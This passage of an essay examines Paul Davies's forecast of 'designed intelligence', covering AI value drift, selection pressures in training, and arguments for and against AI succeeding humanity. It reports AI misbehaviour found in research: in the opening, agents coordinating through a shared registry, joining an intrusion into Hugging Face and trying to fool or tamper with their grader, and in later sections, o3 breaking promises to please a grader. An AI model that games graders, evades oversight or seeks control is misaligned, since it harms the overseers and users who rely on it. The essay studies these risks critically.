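He also asked why an AI would want to disable its safeguards, and a case from the summer of 2026 gives one answer. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave cybersecurity tasks to about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments. The agents found a software registry they could all reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that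 much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents. The pursuit of a better score is enough to explain this, without supposing that the agents wanted to rule anything. Some of them refused or held back, though, so the pressure towards instrumental goals was far from irresistible.

### One mind with no rivals

The best reply Davies could make rests on his claim that DI will have no separate selves. Selection requires competing variants, and if all DI merged into one mind, it would have no rivals. Machines would then not fight over electricity, as Pagel worries they might.

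In their Edge answer, Tracy and Laurin considered how Darwinian selection might produce selfish machines. They supposed that machines would one day control their own supply of electricity and bandwidth, and argued that the survivors would be those with at least one self-related goal, such as becoming more efficient. But they also expected these machines to merge their selves, so they compared them to ants, which are so closely related that self-sacrifice helps pass on their shared genes. They also hoped that having a self would lead machines to feel some empathy for us.

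The example of ants is not very reassuring, because cooperation within a colony doesn't protect the insects it eats. The argument from instrumental goals also applies to a single agent. A DI without rivals would still have a use for resources, and it would have fewer opponents to stop it from taking them.

Merging also doesn't stop selection for good. If a mind continues to improve itself by trying several changes and keeping the version that works best, it is selecting among variants again. Something similar can happen within a single version. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) borrows the idea of a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Such patterns "can gain or lose influence via selection" during training. So even if merging ended the rivalry between separate minds, patterns within the merged mind could still compete.

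### Davies's worry about a million generations

By 2025 Davies himself was worried about successive generations of AI. In *Quantum 2.0*, a Physics World podcast released on 19 November 2025, the interviewer asked why people shouldn't give power to something that understands the world better than they do. Davies was undecided, but he described one danger in detail. He accepted that designers could build a first generation of AIs that embed "roughly speaking, human values", and mentioned Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as a model. But he said that AI is already developing the next generation of AI. In evolution each generation brings "accidents and glitches", and he thought it "very, very unlikely" that the AIs in charge would still embody human values "over a million generations". He found the prospect "really scary" and said it might be unstoppable.

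Davies's argument about generations describes value drift, a gradual change in the goals of AI systems as each generation makes the next. Physics World introduces the episode with a question about machines that "may well prioritize their own survival". Davies makes a narrower prediction, that human values will get lost, and leaves open what will replace them.

This is hard to reconcile with the sentence from 2015. Whether machines will keep the values we give them is a very traditional question, and Davies now treats it as urgent. But the worry fits the end of the essay. A DI many millions of years old has had time for a million generations, so its agenda could be incomprehensible even if its makers started with values much like ours. The worry is also an objection to Raza's locked imperatives, which protect only the machine they are locked into.

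Davies is right that tiny error rates add up, as long as nothing corrects the errors. Suppose each generation has a small, independent risk of losing human values for good. For the values to have at least an even chance of lasting a million generations, that risk must be below about 1 in 1.4 million. If it is 1 in 100,000, the values last that long only about one time in 22,000.

But a computer can copy a file exactly and check that it has done so, which no animal can do with its genes. Correction also limits how far errors can build up. If random errors accumulate uncorrected, the typical distance from the starting point after a million generations is 1,000 times the error in one generation. If each generation also undoes a tenth of the accumulated distance, by comparing itself with a fixed standard, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3 times the error in one generation. And if Omohundro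 and Bostrom are right, an AI that held human values would try to correct such errors, since keeping its goals intact is one of its instrumental goals.

AI may not be able to preserve its values from one generation to the next. A new generation is usually a newly trained system rather than a copy of the old one, and training can change values in ways its designers never notice. The standard can also drift if each generation interprets it for itself.

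### From random errors to selection

Unlike copying errors, which would change values at random, selection would push them in a particular direction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that companies and armies compete, so they copy the AI systems that get results and discard the others. Variation, inheritance and unequal success are enough for evolution, whatever the systems are made of. Hendrycks expected the winners to include systems that deceive people and gather power, because scruples put a system at a disadvantage.

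An equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, separates this mechanism from the one Davies described. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for the training of AI models:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Here *T* is the population's average level of some trait, *s* is how much of the trait each member has, and ω is the factor by which that member becomes more or less common. The covariance measures selection. For example, if half of a model's answers flatter the user, and training makes those answers 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%. The last term, transmission, covers changes in the members themselves, such as Davies's glitches. Hendrycks's argument is about the covariance. A fully merged DI would be a population of one, so the covariance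 would be zero, but the transmission term would remain.

Selection favours selfish machines only where selfishness helps them reproduce, and Brennan and colleagues model an environment that sometimes rewards good conduct instead. In their model, all copies of an agent face the same situation, and only those that take the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. If every copy always chooses the task, the line dies out the first time the rule is rewarded. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

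An agent in this model can learn the right mixture from human rewards, a process Brennan and colleagues call socialization. Later training can undo this learning. For example, an agent that remembers 900 rewards for conduct and 100 for the task in some situation, and acts in the same proportions, breaks the rule 10% of the time. After 400 more rounds that reward only the task, it breaks the rule about 36% of the time, and after 800 such rounds, half the time. With ten times as much socialization, the same change would take ten times as many rounds. An agent that forgets its early experience is more vulnerable.

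A hard prohibition, like Raza's locked imperatives, would not erode in this way, but it would also remain in place if it were mistaken. This account of selection is more hopeful than Hendrycks's, but only while people control the rewards, and in the world Davies imagined in 2025, the AIs would set them.

### Traits that training selects

The most direct current evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This process selects among answers within one model, over far less than a million generations, but it does show whether values can shift when nobody intends them to.

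Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, included a hint from the user in each question, and rewarded only correct answers. A random guess among the four options is right a quarter of the time, so a hint that is right half the time is worth following. Models trained with hints at least that accurate followed almost every hint in a later test where all the hints were wrong. The researchers never rewarded deference to the user itself, but the models learned it because following hints during training made them more likely to give a correct answer and be rewarded.

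In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more worrying trait, reward-seeking, in OpenAI's o3. A reward-seeking model does what it thinks the grader wants, even where its developers or users want something else. Ordinary tests can't detect this when the grader, developers and users all want the same thing. So the researchers took versions of o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

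| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late versions also sided more with the grader on style, while their choices between other authorities changed little. That makes it less likely that they had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

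The result may not hold for every model. In December 2026 the LessWrong user vigji, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo's developers used less reinforcement learning, or less varied tasks, than OpenAI.

A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Højmark and colleagues likewise describe tracking the grader's preferences as a general strategy that scores well in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test such ideas with a mathematical framework for measuring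 which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked the framework on different training pipelines and models.

Developers can also select for traits they want. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios and rewarded beneficial behaviour. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undo them.

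Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues studied successive generations of AIs in which each trained the next, so their work supports Davies only indirectly. The o3 results make it plausible that an AI's values can change unintentionally within one generation, towards whatever the grader appears to want. A late version of o3 that keeps its promises because it thinks the grader likes honesty might stop keeping them when no grader is watching, or when the grader is another AI with different preferences.

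*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to inheritance. It tests whether a judge model's own traits can pass to the model in training through the judge's scores alone. In one version, the trained model moved towards the judge's preference in all eight pairs of runs. The effects were small, and in a test involving elephants and tigers the model moved away from the judge's preference, at least with the wording used in training. If AIs grade their successors, values could change in this way, and people reading the scores would probably miss it.

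For now, developers usually train each major new model from scratch on huge amounts of text, much of it written by humans. That text serves as a roughly fixed standard that brings each generation back towards human ways of thinking, including bad ones. This effect will weaken as AIs write more of the text and do more of the grading.

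## Would it be acceptable for designed minds to supersede humanity?

In the 2015 essay, Davies predicts that designed minds will surpass people, but he doesn't say that this would be good. Whether succession (the passing of control over the future from humans to AI systems) will happen is a separate question from whether it would be desirable. The only change he praises is augmentation, which he thinks could improve human experience "dramatically". He doesn't name the ethical challenges of his three futures, so readers have to work them out from what people would give up in each.

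### Agreeing to come second

In the first future, humans decline enhancement on ethical grounds and "agree" to rank below DI. No institution can agree to that for eight billion people. Governments might sign a treaty, but it would bind everyone who opposed it and everyone born later. People accept constitutions their great-grandparents wrote partly because they can amend them, so whether this agreement would be acceptable depends in large part on whether people could reverse it.

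A treaty could promise that people could take back control from designed intelligence (DI), but the promise would lose its value over time. People who haven't run a power grid for two generations can't simply start again, and a DI with almost any goal would have a reason to stay in charge, because control would help it achieve that goal. The bargain is also odd. If people refuse brain implants because they want to run their own lives, they gain little by letting DI run everything else. Their choice makes more sense if they object to altering human bodies and don't much mind losing control.

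Davies told Physics World in November 2025, "I keep changing my mind on this very topic." In favour, he said that elected leaders "make a hash of things", while the people he most admires change the world by writing, developing technology or starting foundations. He imagined AIs taking care of climate change, supply chains and starvation while people enjoyed a good life. But he feared that later generations of AI would lose human values. Both considerations concern how well AI would govern. They leave out whether people would consent to its rule, and an AI that nobody could remove from power would be a dictator even if it governed well.

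Teslo's main concern in *Handing over humanity* (2026) is consent. The essay is about people in San Francisco who regard a handover to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would be willing to prompt a godlike AI with "please arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and asks where "the consent of most of humanity" comes in.

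*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover to AI, while the general public strongly dislikes it. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had denied that he or the company supports handover, but Williams doubts him. Whether or not Amodei supports it, support among the people building AI can't substitute for everyone else's agreement.

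### Who manages the enhancement

In the second future, people modify their own brains and bodies and then let DI manage the process. Surgical patients also give up control for a few hours, but they judge the result by the same standards as before. Changes to the brain can alter those standards. If DI makes people easier to please, their approval will be poor evidence that it did well.

Asking for consent before each upgrade only partly solves this. Suppose each upgrade preserves 99% of what a person cares about. After 69 upgrades, only about half is left, although the person agreed to every one. Growing up also changes much of what a six-year-old cares about, so change alone isn't the objection. Who controls the change matters more. To stay independent, enhanced people would need to be able to refuse the next upgrade without consequences they couldn't bear, and to understand it well enough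 to know when to refuse. The second condition would be hard to meet if, as Davies says, they remained inferior to the DI in charge.

Davies raised a milder version of this worry in 2025. Helmets with quantum sensors can detect the brain's tiny magnetic fields, which could let a wearer control a robot arm or connect to the internet. He wondered whether such a connection enhances what it means to be human or makes each person "just a mere node in something much bigger", and he left the question open. One rough test is whether the person would still have plans if the connection failed. Someone who uses the helmet to control a robot arm would, though with fewer ways to carry them out, while someone who has become a node might not.

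Enhancement may also be a threat to people who don't want it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who reject replacement by AI still want the biological species to be replaced by humans who have merged with machines or been uploaded to computers. Torres opposes both kinds of replacement. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes meeting a biologist whose view was close to the second, at a New York symposium in September 2025. He wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans, after which people should "take it off the leash". He accepted that only a select group would make it through.

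### Surviving a merger

In the third future, augmented humans merge with DI. Whether anyone survives the merger depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that a person is a pattern rather than the matter that carries it. He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a brain layer by layer with a simulation, while the patient stays awake and notices no change. But he also expected that minds would later combine and reshuffle their parts until identity lost its present meaning.

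The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, intention and character, which comes in degrees. He thought fusing with someone else need not be as bad as dying, and compared it to marriage, which can go well or badly.

A marriage joins only two people, though. Suppose all eight billion people merge, with their memories intact and DI adding nothing of its own. Each person then supplies only one eight-billionth of the mind that decides what to do next, so a person's memories could survive almost completely while their intentions count for almost nothing. A looser union would preserve more of each person, but it wouldn't be a merger with the DI that Davies describes, which has no individual selves. People who join that DI don't survive as separate people, even if their memories do.

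Not everyone would call this a loss. Davies told the interviewer, without taking sides, that some religions regard immersion in a cosmic consciousness as progress, whereas the Western tradition is suspicious of surrendering part of one's humanity to a larger system. The contrast is rough, since Christian mystics sought union with God and several Hindu schools hold that the soul stays distinct. Religious believers also usually have some idea of what they hope to join and think it supremely good, which nobody could say of a mind with an "incomprehensible agenda".

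### What a mind without selves would be worth

Davies writes that DI will be far removed from human individual thinking "and its accompanying qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as how pain feels or how red looks. He could mean that DI will have very different experiences or that it will have none. The difference matters a great deal to whether DI's existence would be worth anything. In 2025 he imagined a conscious quantum AI whose experiences would be incomprehensible to us, which suggests the first reading.

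If DI feels nothing, it can still prove theorems and build beautiful things. In 1903, G. E. Moore asked readers to compare a beautiful world with an ugly one, neither of which anyone would ever see, and he thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Few people would trade humanity for Moore's beautiful world. Bostrom compared a technologically magnificent society with no conscious beings in it to a Disneyland without children.

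If DI does have experiences, the absence of selves is less of a problem. Classical utilitarians think pleasure is good whoever has it, and the Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva argued in the eighth century that suffering should be relieved even though no self owns it. But a mind without selves would have no friendship, love or generosity within it, because these need at least two parties. It would also have no loneliness or cruelty.

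If a merged DI is a single subject and replaces eight billion people, its life must contain eight billion times as much well-being as an average human life to keep total well-being the same. Nobody knows whether a mind that thinks billions of times as much as a human also feels billions of times as much. Even if it does, the gain goes to DI and doesn't compensate the people it replaces.

DI as Davies describes it is therefore unusually hard to defend as a successor to humanity. A defender needs a reason to believe its existence would be good, and that is difficult to find when nobody can understand its aims and experiences.

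### Consciousness in other materials

Some philosophers doubt that a machine could feel anything at all. A 2026 draft by Pober and Schwitzgebel, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, offers a new reason to think that consciousness doesn't require Earth's biology. Their argument has three premises:

1. The universe contains, over its whole history, at least a thousand species capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation.
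2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.

A thousand species is only one per billion galaxies, whereas the median estimate in one survey of scientists was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. They use chemistry to support the second premise. Life on Earth uses one set of 20 amino acids out of a vast number of possible sets, and in clouds of sulphuric acid, life might build carbon chains that use silicon where ours use nitrogen or phosphorus. They accept that life based on silicon chains instead of carbon chains is almost certainly impossible.

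The third premise rests on Pober and Schwitzgebel's Copernican Principle of Consciousness. Just as astronomers assume that Earth has no special position in the universe, we should assume, without evidence to the contrary, that we aren't special among sophisticated species in being conscious. If only 2% of them were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky. A sceptic could answer that only conscious beings can wonder about their luck, so they would find themselves conscious however rare consciousness was. Pober and Schwitzgebel have a better argument against restricting consciousness to species with our chemistry. If the restriction were right, species with a different chemistry ought to lack some important ability, and Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason to expect that.

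Pober and Schwitzgebel conclude that humanlike consciousness may need humanlike material, but that other kinds may not. They don't claim that a computer could feel what a human feels. An older argument involves replacing a brain's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job, so that the person never reports a change. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with critics that no chip could do this, because neurons respond to blood flow, diffusing gases and slow internal changes as well as to electrical signals.

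Pober would assume that today's chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel thinks it arbitrary to rule them out once other materials are allowed. In a companion paper, *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026), they argue that the outward signs of consciousness are weak evidence in a machine built to imitate them. This reason for doubt doesn't apply to an alien species that evolved independently.

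Davies can't easily use the argument, because he guesses that we are alone in the observable universe and so would reject the first premise. He may not need it, since his DI is partly living tissue. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues, against Pober and Schwitzgebel, that mind is inseparable from its material and must show signs of a living system that maintains itself. Cultured neurons might pass that test, though computer chips would not.

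At most, Pober and Schwitzgebel's argument shows that a successor made of different materials from humans could be conscious. It doesn't identify which materials can support consciousness, and a conscious successor could still be miserable or cruel.

### Reasons to welcome a successor

Moravec thought of intelligent robots as humanity's children. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we have nothing more to contribute. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, also compares AIs to children. According to a *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred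 about human DNA". But killing people is wrong because of what it does to them, whether or not their DNA is sacred.

Sutton gave a fuller case in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called succession to AI or augmented humans inevitable, for four reasons:

- no one authority runs the world
- researchers will work out how intelligence works
- they won't stop at the human level
- the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time

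He then gave three reasons to be glad if designed minds supersede humanity. He said that understanding intelligence would complete a project thousands of years old, that the current state of the world is "pretty bad", and that the universe would pass from an age of replication to an age of design. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, he said, while "designed intelligence" is intelligence that we understand.

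Sutton uses the same phrase as Davies, but his reason for pride is almost the opposite of Davies's forecast that DI will be beyond our understanding. Sutton's reason also doesn't fit current AI models, whose abilities come from training that their developers only partly understand.

Patel accepted the four steps but didn't find them reassuring. He said that future humans could be Nazis, and that kinship wouldn't make anyone happy to hand them power. Parents don't plan their children's careers, but they do try to teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that people share universal values, but agreed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because people can't meaningfully volunteer for something that will happen whether they agree or not. In a talk the following February, *The future of AI* (2026),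 he still called AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development and said people should embrace it with courage and pride.

Unlike Sutton, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella requires that humanity's replacement be a "worthy successor". He organised the symposium on this subject that Samuel attended, and on his podcast, The Trajectory, he explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". At the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame that humanity carries. If AI could carry it much further and create forms of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? By this standard, a DI that felt nothing would be unworthy however clever it was. People would need to know whether a DI was conscious before handing over to it, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

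### Whose interests come first

Samuel replies to Faggella that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". She quotes Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which urges people "to remain profoundly human", but finds this insufficient as a guide because humans have always changed themselves, starting with the farmed diet that reshaped their jaws. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build a technology they believe could be catastrophic feel torn, and that devaluing humanity is one way to resolve the conflict. That may explain why successionism appeals to them, but it doesn't show that successionism is false.

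Samuel's point would also apply to a conscious DI, which would presumably be valuable to itself. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He has a point if they have interests. But a duty not to mistreat DI once it exists is different from a duty to create it, and neither requires people to give it control of everything.

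The opponents' case is also stronger because people alive now can be wronged by losing their lives or their say in the future, whereas a DI that nobody builds can't be wronged. Utilitarians who count the happiness of every possible being equally would reject this distinction, and for them a large enough gain for DI could outweigh any human loss. On most other views, existing people have a claim that such a gain can't simply override.

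The claim is strongest against a violent or imposed takeover. It is weaker if succession takes centuries, nobody dies early or loses a vote against their will, and each generation freely chooses to have fewer children and leave more to designed intelligence. Anyone who still objects has to argue that humanity's continued existence matters in itself, beyond its value to the people alive at the time.
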